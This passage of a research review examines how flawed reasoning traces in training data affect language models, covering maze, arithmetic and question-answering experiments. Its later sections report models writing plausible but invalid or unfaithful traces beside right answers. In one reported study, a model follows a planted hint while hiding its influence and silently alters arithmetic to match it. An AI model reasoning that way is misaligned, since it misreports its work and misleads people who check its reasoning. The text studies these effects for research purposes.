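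Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the model imitates the format of reasoning without acquiring genuine mathematical understanding. The imitation part is well supported, but the model solved 81% of MATH500 after training on ten good examples, which it could not have done by copying a format alone. It must already have had most of the necessary skill, and the examples got it to use that skill. Models that lacked the skill gained almost nothing. The same ten-example training moved DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9% to 10.2% and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 3.7% to 3.9%.

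### Gains beyond mathematics

Wrong-answer traces look even better in some of the most recent experiments. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained five models on either right-answer or wrong-answer maths traces from Qwen3-8B. Both kinds of trace led to about the same scores on maths tests, but the wrong-answer traces led to much higher scores on other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, scored 73.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on wrong-answer traces and 61.0% after training on right-answer ones. Tian and colleagues think the variety of the errors keeps a model from overfitting to a few solution templates.

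There are reasons to be careful with this result. Training on either kind of trace lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score, from 66.5% to 62.1% with wrong-answer traces and to 42.0% with right-answer traces, so the advantage of wrong-answer traces was that they did less damage. It is also unclear how much bad reasoning the wrong-answer traces contained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 3,660 of them by type of error, it put 71% under "Evaluation System", a label that seems to be more about how the answer was marked than about the argument, and only 195 under "Logical". In a second experiment, which used traces from MMLU questions, almost half of the errors were logical. The average advantage of wrong-answer traces outside the training subject was about 12 points in the first experiment (maths to general reasoning) and 2 in the second (general reasoning to maths).

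In the newest of these studies, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added about 98,000 wrong-answer traces to 39,000 right-answer ones. This further improved Qwen2.5-7B's results outside mathematics and brought them level with those from reinforcement learning. But the enlarged set was three and a half times as big, and Hou and colleagues found that bigger sets include more of the rare solution methods, so the wrong answers may have helped mainly by adding variety.

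### Local slips and errors that spread

A corrupted digit and a false premise affect the rest of a trace differently. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied this difference in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, a year before Li and colleagues randomised their digits. They taught arithmetic to Pythia-410m, a small open model, using program-generated traces so they could control exactly what went wrong. Static noise, in their terms, changes the text after the calculation is complete, while dynamic noise changes a value during the calculation, so that later steps use the wrong value.

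Take 47 + 38:

- **Correct:** 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 85.
- **Local slip:** 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 6. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 85.
- **Spreading error:** 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 6. Then 4 + 3 + 6 = 13. The answer is 135.

The model still learned addition perfectly when every training example contained local errors and 70% of the digits were corrupt. Errors that spread to later steps did far more harm. When they affected more than half of the newly created values, the model failed at every task, including addition.

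Simple probability helps explain why random digits do so little harm. Suppose a fraction c of the digits is replaced at random. The right digit then appears with probability

$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{10}$$

and each wrong digit with probability c/10. At c = 0.7, that makes 0.37 for the right digit and 0.07 for each of the nine others. The right digit is still five times as likely as any rival, so a model that learns these frequencies and writes the likeliest digit will be correct, even though most of the digits it learned from were wrong. At c = 1, all ten digits are equally likely and there is nothing left to learn. This fits the collapse from 62.0% to 2.7% in Li and colleagues' experiment.

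The calculation assumes that the model can work out the right digit from a context full of errors. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that it does this by drawing on several earlier steps, so that no single bad step misleads it. When an error spreads, the model can't use the later steps to correct for it, because they are all consistent with the error.

For the same reason, experiments with random digits reveal little about plausible mistakes. In the local slip, a reader can see that the carried 6 has turned back into a 1. But after a spreading error, every later line is consistent with the mistake and reads well. The false rule about average speeds is an error of this kind, and if many training examples use it, the wrong step becomes the most likely one. Models may therefore be most resistant to the errors that readers catch most easily.

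### Why wrong traces help

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations, that wrong-answer traces contain many correct steps and that a student learns more easily from a similar model's text than from human writing. Yang and colleagues' ten examples suggest a third, that fine-tuning brings out skills the student already has.

The correct steps clearly matter. Accuracy fell steadily as Chandra and colleagues replaced them with nonsense, and when they read 20 wrong-answer traces by hand, they found only minor problems in 13. A natural error also tends to spoil only the steps after it, which may be why wrong-answer traces did so much less harm than Havrilla and Iyer's heavily corrupted ones. But correct steps can't explain all of the benefit, since garbled examples helped too.

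There is good evidence that human solutions did poorly partly because their style differed from the model's own. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on the various model-written sets, so it predicted the human text less well. Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own words without changing the logic. Training on the rewritten versions raised Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH500 from 0.17 to 0.20. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, went from 0.30 to 0.37, above the 0.34 it reached with right-answer traces. Hou and colleagues likewise found that traces from a model closely related to the student can be more useful than traces from a stronger one.

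Style can't make up for bad reasoning, however. The fully flawed traces had a starting loss of 0.59, about the same as the good ones, but produced the worst model of all. A low training loss can also be misleading. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 with models trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning tests, apparently because those traces branch off into alternatives so often. Removing the traces that branched most improved the results by 3.6% on average.

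The idea that training draws out existing skills explains the results that the other explanations do not. It explains why a strong maths model improved with ten garbled examples, and why ten good examples did not help weak models. It also suggests why right answers mattered so much on Countdown, where the models had little skill to draw out and had to learn the method from the traces. If this is correct, wrong steps do the least harm on problems the student could have solved anyway, and should do more harm on unfamiliar tasks, where a developer would most want to rely on a teacher.

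### What a better score leaves open

All of these studies score final answers. Chandra and colleagues say they did so because checking every output by hand was impractical, and they call for better ways to verify individual steps. A higher score could mean that the student kept the good steps and dropped the bad ones, or that it reaches more right answers through unsound reasoning.

A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how often its reasoning is sound. Suppose that a model answers 44% of questions correctly, roughly what Yuan and colleagues' 7B student managed after training on wrong-answer traces, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 95% of the time. If unsound reasoning leads to the right answer 20% of the time, about 32% of the model's traces are sound. If it does so 40% of the time, only about 7% are. (These success rates are invented, and nobody measured the real ones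 in these experiments.) Jiang and colleagues' results for their medical student model suggest that reasoning can get worse without accuracy falling. A judge model found more wrong steps in the student's traces after training, even on questions the student had answered correctly both before and after.

It is also unclear whether the new traces would convince people, because the experiments did not test this with any readers. A model that opens with "Wait" before it has said anything would probably make a careful reader suspicious. Wrong-answer traces whose steps are in order lack that warning sign, so a student trained on them could have become both more accurate overall and more convincing when wrong.

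## Whether models reproduce the wrong steps

Someone has to check the steps a student model writes to find out whether it keeps the good ones and drops the bad ones. This is slow when the steps are in ordinary prose, and people can disagree about the results. A few research teams have instead used tasks where a program can check every step, and have measured both trace validity (whether all the steps pass) and answer accuracy. Their models reproduced the wrong steps they had trained on, and often gave a correct answer immediately afterwards.

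### Mazes and swapped traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start cell and a goal cell, and the model has to write a plan, or list of moves, from start to goal. A plan counts as right if it never enters a wall and ends at the goal, even if a shorter route exists. The researchers trained the models from scratch, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no English text, so the models had no reasoning habits from earlier training.

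Before the plan, the model writes a trace in the format of A*, a standard search method. A* explores the maze outward from the start. It keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. At each turn it takes the most promising cell on the open list, moves it to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. The trace is a log of these operations. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the log might begin like this:

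- create 1 3 c0 c3
- close 1 3 c0 c3
- create 1 4 c1 c2

The last line adds cell (1, 4) to the open list and gives its distance as one step from the start and at least two from the goal.

The checker replays the log line by line and keeps its own copy of the two lists. It rejects a trace if a line is malformed, if the log adds a wall or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or if it closes a cell it never opened. The log also has to reach the goal, and the path it implies has to match the model's plan. A valid trace is therefore a real derivation of the plan, though possibly an inefficient one.

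The researchers built two kinds of training set from the same 500,000 mazes. In one, each maze came with a correct plan and the trace of an A* search through that maze. In the other, they shuffled the traces, so each maze came with its correct plan but the trace of a search through a different maze. They trained another model on the plans alone.

They did all this for Wilson mazes, which have no loops. They then repeated the correct and swapped versions for mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier maze-solving model. These have randomly placed walls and often several routes. The tests added two more kinds of maze without loops, Kruskal and DFS, and Drunkard's Walk mazes, which have open, cave-like areas. The table gives the share of plans that were right and, in brackets, the share of those right plans that had a valid trace.

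| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, no traces | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, correct traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% (0%) | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% (0%) |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% (0%) | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% (0%) |
| DFS | 0.0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% (0%) |
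| Drunkard's Walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% (0%) | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% (0%) |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% (0%) | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (0%) |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct traces produced a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans had a valid trace. The model trained on swapped traces produced a correct plan 83.3% of the time but never produced a valid trace. With 1,000 test mazes, the 3.4-point gap is too small to show that swapping helped, but swapping plainly did no harm. On Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model did far better, and it still led by 86.8% to 64.9% when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

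Every trace from the swapped model was wrong, but most were well-formed logs of a search that didn't match the given maze. Across all five test sets, the first error in 59% of the traces was closing a cell that the log had never opened, usually because the search began somewhere other than the maze's start. In another 31%, the first error was a move into a wall. Only 10% were malformed, compared with 36% for the model trained on correct traces.

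Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid ones either, especially on longer problems. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes that needed traces of that length, 87.9% of the model's correct plans had a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct plan only 16.2% of the time, and about half of those plans had an invalid trace.

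### Rewarding the plan

Next, the researchers gave these models reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes. For the model that had learned from correct Searchformer-style traces, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the valid share of its right plans fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A share can fall just because the total has grown, so it helps to turn these figures into counts per 1,000 mazes:

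| Stage of reinforcement learning | Right plan, valid trace | Right plan, invalid trace | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 456 | 106 | 438 |
| Halfway | 538 | 286 | 176 |
| End | 387 | 504 | 109 |

In the first half of training, the model gained correct plans with both valid and invalid traces. In the second half, it lost 151 correct plans with valid traces and gained 218 with invalid ones. Ye and colleagues' formula for the expected reward allows for this. Over all five test sets, the share of fully valid traces fell from 39.7% to 32.8%, so the whole gain in accuracy came from correct plans with invalid traces.

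The kind of error also changed. Malformed traces fell from 31% to 22% of the total, while traces whose first error was closing an unopened cell rose from 18% to 40%. The logs looked more like proper logs but contained more illegal steps. Anyone who knows the format can spot a malformed line, but a reader has to keep track of the whole search to notice that a closed cell was never opened.

This did not happen to the model that had learned from correct Wilson traces. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the valid share of its right plans edged up from 97.1% to 98.2%. Reinforcement learning doesn't always damage valid reasoning, then, but it didn't repair invalid reasoning in any of these runs. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces. (Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, report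 that reinforcement learning restored a small model's accuracy after training on corrupted maths traces, but they scored only final answers.)

### Word problems with checkable steps

Mazes are an odd test of reasoning, and the results look different in school arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the maze study, used computer-generated word problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that take up to 23.

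In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21. The question is how many organs each manatee has, and the right step adds its glands to its ilea, 21 + 18. (The total is 39, but the trace shows 16 because these problems count in a circle of 23, as a clock does in 12.) If a trace instead adds the number of manatees in the marsh to the number of ilea, it also gets 21 + 18, so the total and every later line will be right. But adding animals to organs makes no sense, and the checker rejects the step.

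The researchers trained models on correct traces, on swapped traces and on traces with the tokens in their opening sentences scrambled. They also trained one model to answer without a trace. The table shows how often each model answered correctly. Always answering 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
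| Opening scrambled (21% of the text) | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Opening scrambled (29% of the text) | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models again copied what they had trained on. The swapped models wrote steps about some other problem, the scrambled ones wrote a jumble followed by tidy sentences, and none of them produced a valid trace. But here swapping lowered accuracy. The swapped model's 81.7% comes mainly from short problems, and it did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace. On problems longer than any in training, it was barely better than always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the steps does matter for harder problems, though a model can still benefit a lot from a partly unreadable trace.

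A still smaller experiment also suggests that a trace's content can matter a great deal. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, taught models of about a million parameters to find the deepest path in a set of nested brackets. In one version of the task, accuracy on unfamiliar depths was 80.5% without a trace, 98.0% with correct steps, and 4.3% when dots replaced the steps.

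The most worrying model in Puduppully and colleagues' study is the one that had learned only from correct traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers had an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, or 750 of 2,376. About half of those 750 traces were well formed, defined each symbol before using it, and had correct arithmetic, so they passed every check that doesn't require going back to the problem. Nearly all of that half were invalid because a step used the wrong quantity, as in the marsh manatees example above. The model had learned what a good solution looks like, and it kept writing text that looked like one even when the problems were too long for it.

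So a developer who removed every error from the training data would still get some unsound arguments that end in right answers. To measure how much damage flawed examples do, we have to compare a model trained on them with one that wasn't, using problems of the same difficulty.

### When only some of the traces are wrong

Swapping every trace is extreme, because real training sets mix good traces with bad ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes.

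| Share of traces swapped | Right plans | Right plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 30.3% |

Accuracy fell as the researchers mixed in swapped traces, but when they swapped all of them, it recovered to at least the level of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency helps a model more than meaning does. That seems right for the mazes, but the word problems count against it as a general rule, because the swapped traces there were just as consistent and didn't help.

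Validity did not fall in proportion to the share of bad traces. Even with half the traces swapped, about four fifths of the correct plans had a valid trace. This may be partly a selection effect, since the figure covers only correct plans and the model may have failed more often when it wrote a trace for another maze.

Puduppully and colleagues saw something similar with a harmless flaw. They padded training traces with calculations that the question didn't need, in random order. When they padded 90% of the traces, 73.9% of the model's own traces on 15-operation problems still had no padding. About 38% of those problems had no unneeded calculations to add, but on the rest, well over half of the model's traces were free of padding, compared with only a tenth of the training examples.

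The explanation that worked for random digits may also apply here. A trace can be mismatched or padded in many ways but can fit the problem in far fewer, so a fitting first step can be the single most likely one even when most of the training examples begin with something else. This can't be the whole explanation, because validity did collapse in the mazes once three quarters of the traces were wrong. If it is broadly correct, models will tend to favor fitting steps over errors that vary from one example to the next, but not over a false rule that the teacher applies every time.

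### Right answers beside wrong facts

All of these models learned an artificial language from scratch. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, worked with pretrained models and English sentences. They used questions answerable from a passage of text and reduced the reasoning to two steps that a program can check: classification, in which the model identifies the type of question, and retrieval, in which it picks out the fact that answers the question.

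One question in the CoTemp QA test set is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, given a list of his jobs. A correct trace labels the relation between the two jobs "during" and cites the fact that he worked from 1964 to 1975 at the History Museum of Armenia, which is the answer. For the wrong traces, the researchers chose a wrong relation and a wrong fact for every question but kept the right answer. A small Llama model trained on these traces wrote that the relation was "overlap", cited a job at the Royal Air Force College in February 1959, and then answered "History Museum of Armenia".

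The researchers repeated the test on MARCO, which consists of real search queries, and on bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles.

| Test | Model | Right answers: no traces | Right answers: correct traces | Right answers: wrong traces | Right classification: correct traces | Right classification: wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33% | 52.88% | 63.88% | 47.06% | 20.36% |
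| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65% | 39.55% | 45.58% | 39.09% | 18.80% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88% | 82.02% | 79.30% | 60.03% | 21.57% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 6.9% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.41% | 95.21% | 60.64% | 17.82% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.41% | 86.17% | 61.70% | 3.46% |

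Training on wrong traces made the classification step much less accurate in all seven rows. It had a smaller effect on answer accuracy, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. On CoTemp QA, training Qwen3-1.7B on wrong traces instead of correct ones raised answer accuracy from 52.88% to 63.88% but lowered classification accuracy from 47.06% to 20.36%. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, answer accuracy fell slightly, from 82.02% to 79.30%. CoTemp QA has four relations, so random guessing would get the classification right 25% of the time. All three models trained on wrong traces did a little worse than that. They had learned to put the name of a relation in that position, but the name they chose had almost nothing to do with the question.

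The retrieval step is harder to interpret than the classification step, and is weaker evidence of whether models copy wrong steps. Qwen3-1.7B's retrieval accuracy on CoTemp QA fell from 78.99% to 56.92%, so the model still often cited the right fact even though its training traces never did. On MARCO, both models scored higher on retrieval after training on wrong facts, an odd result that casts doubt on the measure.

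Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the models trained on wrong traces were more likely to answer correctly when their trace was correct. They found no statistically significant link for either small model and conclude that trace and answer are independent. That conclusion goes too far, because such a test can miss a real link. For one model, the test statistic was 2.93, not far below the significance threshold of 3.84.

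In a study from the same paper, 100 people rated traces from 1 to 5. Each person saw five questions with one type of trace: DeepSeek-R1's long traces, another model's summaries of them, another model's explanations of them, or the short correct traces in the two-step format. The short traces were rated best, scoring 4.86 for helping the reader understand why the model had reached its conclusion, against 3.31 for R1's. R1's traces were the most tiring to read, but they were the best training data for three of the four student models.

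None of the 100 people saw a wrong trace, so the study did not test whether wrong traces deceive readers. The wrong traces had the same wording and length as the ones people found clearest, so a reader might well find them just as clear. But anyone who checked the Royal Air Force College against the question would notice that something was wrong.

### Whether to read traces as thought

Most of the people behind these studies belong to one research group at Arizona State University. Based on the studies, the group argues in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) that researchers should stop describing the text before an answer as reasoning or thinking and call it "intermediate tokens" instead.

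The group argues that readers recognise words such as "aha" or "wait" from human scratch work and assume that they mark the same events in a trace. Training doesn't ensure this, because developers reward the answer and ignore the text before it. The text therefore need not be a valid argument, and where a program can check it, it often isn't one. The human-sounding passages may simply echo the human writing that the model trained on. Making traces sound more human would then give people unfounded confidence, and the group advises verifying the answer itself. They suggest thinking of a trace as text that a model adds to its own prompt because the addition makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader.

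They say that traces need not have meaning, not that traces never do. They make an exception for instructions that a model sends to other software, which that software must be able to interpret.

The experiments support the advice about trust better than the claim about thought. A right answer was weak evidence for a valid trace, especially on problems harder than those in training. But the checkers test only whether a trace is a valid derivation, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. The swapped mazes are the strongest evidence for the group's view, because a log of a search through one maze can hardly record how the model solved another. They don't show what the model does with such a log, and finding that out requires intervening on the trace.

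Pretraining on ordinary language did not stop a model from copying logs of the wrong maze in an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* log written out as English sentences. Training on correct traces gave 100% correct plans on new Wilson mazes, all with valid traces. Training on swapped traces gave 98.0% correct plans and no valid traces. This partly answers the objection that tiny models with rigid templates may have little in common with large pretrained ones. The tiny maze models learn only two commands and some coordinates, while a pretrained model is trained on millions of real arguments and might detect a step that doesn't fit.

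It did change how much the meaning of the traces mattered. Qwen3-8B already solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on plans alone, so traces could add little there. On the harder DFS mazes, it solved 78.2% after training without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. As in the word problems, correct traces helped, here by about 21 points, and swapped ones did not. The evidence that traces help regardless of their meaning therefore comes mainly from the mazes that small models learned from scratch.

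Even Qwen3-8B was writing templates, and there is less evidence from free prose. Jiang and colleagues' medical student model seemed to write worse steps after distillation. But Yeadon and colleagues found that when frontier models answered correctly, their supporting arguments almost never failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steps and answers are largely unrelated. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small models to frontier systems.

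Model size has so far made little difference to whether models copy errors. Models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters learned the form of their training traces, including the errors, and reproduced it alongside answers that were often right. But the errors were crude, such as a search through the wrong maze or a fact about the wrong decade. Bhambri and colleagues expect the same result from a trace with a single wrong label or fact, but they did not test this. None of these experiments used a flaw like the mean-of-speeds rule, which fits the given problem and produces the right total.

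## How the written steps stop driving the answer

If a model writes out a search through the wrong maze and then gives a correct plan, it probably found the plan some other way. Training can produce this habit without any incentive to deceive. If the written steps in the training examples are unreliable, a model predicts the answers better by ignoring them.

### Two routes to an answer

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 worked sums, each with a question, one written step and an answer. All the answers are right, but 100 of the steps contain a wrong number. A good example and a faulty one might look like this:

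- 6 × 4 − 5 → 24 − 5 → 19
- 6 × 4 − 5 → 31 − 5 → 19

The model can learn to work out the answer from the written step, which gives 26 in the faulty example and the right answer for only 900 of the 1,000 sums. It can also learn to ignore the step and work from the question, which could give the right answer every time. In general, if the step is wrong in a fraction e of the examples while the answer stays right, a model that uses the step is right at most about 1 − e of the time, a limit that doesn't apply to a model that works from the question alone. Fine-tuning favours whichever method predicts the next token better, so it pushes the model towards working from the question, provided the model can learn to do the whole sum at once.

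The ceiling applies during training, when the model predicts each answer after reading the example's step rather than one of its own. On a new question, the model writes its own step. If that step is right, both routes lead to the same answer, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal which route the model takes.

This pressure arises when wrong steps come before a right answer that doesn't follow from them, like the miracle steps in competition solutions. Flaws like the cyclist's mean-of-speeds rule don't create it. The rule is false, but the answer of 15 follows from it, so a model loses nothing by working from the written step. Answer filtering keeps the traces that create the pressure and discards many in which the answer did depend on the wrong step.

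### Sums with misprints

Wang, Alazali and Zhong tested this in February 2026, in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained very small models from scratch on two million chains of the form

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap round at 97, so 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. (In half of the chains, the minus is a plus.)

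The researchers then added two kinds of misprint. With probability ε₁, they replaced either a or b in the question, chosen by a coin toss, with a random number from 0 to 96. With probability ε₂, they replaced d in the written step with a random number from the same range. The final answer was always correct for the original question, so ε₁ is roughly how often the question doesn't match the answer, and ε₂ is roughly how often the step doesn't. The accuracy of the question route is therefore limited too, to about 1 − ε₁.

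They measured faithfulness in two ways. One measure takes the chains in which the model itself wrote a wrong step and counts how many still end in the right answer. The other replaces d in the model's own step with a random number and counts how often the model's likeliest answer stays the same. Both should be near zero for a stepwise model, which works from the written step, and high for a skip-step model, which works from the question. (A further measure compares the model's full set of answer probabilities before and after the replacement.)

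Wang and colleagues trained separate models with question noise (ε₁) between 1% and 50% and step noise (ε₂) between 0.1% and 90%. At each level of question noise, both measures stayed close to zero until step noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. With 1% question noise, the threshold lies between 1% and 10% step noise.

If only the loss mattered, the models should switch from the step to the question as soon as the step is less reliable. At low noise, they kept using the step even when it was slightly less reliable. They also used it with no noise, when both routes predict every answer perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since finishing from the step takes one operation and starting from the question takes two. To check whether position was responsible, they put the simpler expression first and the harder one second. The model still relied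 on the simpler one.

Models tolerated more step noise before they began skipping the written step when the gap in difficulty between skipping it and using it was wider. The models with the wider gap were trained on questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, where skipping the step means doing three operations at once, while using it still means doing one. This test also used a smaller modulus, 29, which may account for some of the difference. The result suggests that wrong steps damage faithfulness most on problems that the model could nearly solve without writing out steps.

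### Changing route during training

The same model can take both routes at different times. With ε₁ at 1% and ε₂ at 10%, it first learned the format within about 1,000 training steps. It then worked from the written step and got about 90% of answers right, which is the ceiling for that route (1 − ε₂). After a plateau, it switched to working from the question, and accuracy rose to about 99%, the ceiling for the other route (1 − ε₁).

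A short calculation predicts where training should end. When the question and the step point to different answers, the odds that the question is the reliable one are

$$\frac{\varepsilon_2\,(1-\varepsilon_1)}{\varepsilon_1\,(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

if we leave out lucky coincidences and cases where both are wrong. The outcomes of the three main runs fit:

| Question noise ε₁ | Step noise ε₂ | Odds in favour of the question | Where training ended |
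|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11 to 1 | works from the question |
| 10% | 10% | 1 to 1 | uses both |
| 10% | 1% | 1 to 11 | works from the step |

The switch also weakens answer filtering, which removes flawed steps only if the answers depend on them. Suppose two models each write a wrong step on 100 of 1,000 new questions. In the stepwise model, nearly all of those wrong steps lead to wrong answers, so the filter removes them. The skip-step model answers almost all 1,000 questions correctly, so the filter keeps nearly all 100 flawed traces, which can then be used to train the next model.

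More training made the reasoning less faithful here, and Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged fine-tuning could do the same to larger models. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, by contrast, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained models on clean traces to compare or sort items by looking up facts about them, and faithfulness improved late in training. Partway through, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace, especially on harder problems, but later the traces and answers agreed more closely.

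The two results are compatible, because a model trained on clean traces can follow them without losing accuracy. But Pengmei and colleagues measured only whether the trace and the answer were both right, which can happen without one causing the other. When they intervened on the internal activity of models that wrote traces, they found no clear causal link from particular tokens to the answer in either task.

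### Doubt that never reaches the page

During the plateau, the model in the misprint experiment gave the shared answer when the question and the step agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagreed. Its uncertainty rose for a while even as its loss kept falling, and its internal activity began to differ more between consistent and inconsistent chains. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification, and suggest that ordinary next-token training prepares models to check their own reasoning later.

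The model seems to detect the conflict but writes nothing about it, so the trace looks as tidy as before. The internal signal also fades once the model settles on following the question. Guessing evenly across all the numbers is a poor response to a conflict. When the question and the step are equally reliable, splitting the probability between their two answers gives a loss of about 0.7 if one of them is right, while spreading it over 97 numbers gives about 4.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model trained with equal noise was simply stuck guessing evenly.

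The general pattern held when the researchers changed the modulus and the format, but the details were less stable. Training sets that differed only in their random seed led to different switching times, and sometimes to a different final route. A five-layer model switched to the question route so quickly that the period of uncertainty disappeared, though it came back when the researchers also raised the modulus to 113.

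They also argue that shortcuts make skipping more likely, based on questions such as (a − b) × c with c equal to 0. I would not put much weight on that test, because a model that faithfully uses its written result for a − b also answers 0, whatever that result is.

### Four stages of one model

Developers of large models don't add misprints at a known rate, so the evidence from real training is less direct. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers have published its intermediate versions, and Arav Dhoot used four of them in a 2026 case study:

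1. the pretrained model
2. the model after supervised fine-tuning
3. the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses
4. the model after reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Dhoot chose 100 multiple-choice questions that the pretrained model could answer at least sometimes, and collected 20 responses to each from every version. The prompt included a block of made-up metadata that listed a wrong option as the answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each response that gave this option mentioned the metadata's influence.

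The pretrained model chose the planted option in about one response in ten, and rarely admitted why. Most of those responses were long, repetitive rambling, so they are weak evidence about concealment. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled that rate, but the model hid the option's influence in only 43% of those responses, the lowest share of any stage. In about half of the cases, the model worked out the right answer, pointed out the mismatch and chose the planted option anyway.

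After DPO, the concealed share rose above 50%. In an estimated 42% of cases, the model changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered some arithmetic, without saying so, to make the result match the planted option. Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to choose the planted option, but barely changed how often it hid the influence when it did choose that option.

A trace with a dropped minus sign is both unsound and unfaithful, and it could easily convince a reader who doesn't redo the calculation. But the study doesn't isolate flawed data as the cause, because each stage changed the examples, the training method and the amount of training together, and nobody varied the share of wrong steps. The comparison also covers only one model and fewer than 400 hint-following responses per stage. If anything, the imitation stage produced the most open responses of the four.

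### Planting an argument in the trace

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) altered models' reasoning on 7,186 test items from seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of a model's reasoning trace, let the model continue, and compared the result with its ordinary response.

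A model passes an item if it meets two conditions. Both responses must hold one position from the reasoning through to the answer, or openly explain any change. The planted argument must also change the position that the model takes in its later reasoning or its answer. Han and colleagues count only items where the planted argument opposes the model's original view. They compared training stages in two families of models with 7 billion parameters:

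| Training | MiMo-7B: passed | MiMo-7B: items counted | Olmo-3-7B: passed | Olmo-3-7B: items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3% | 69% | 65.9% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 74% | 61.4% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 72% | 50.9% | 73% |

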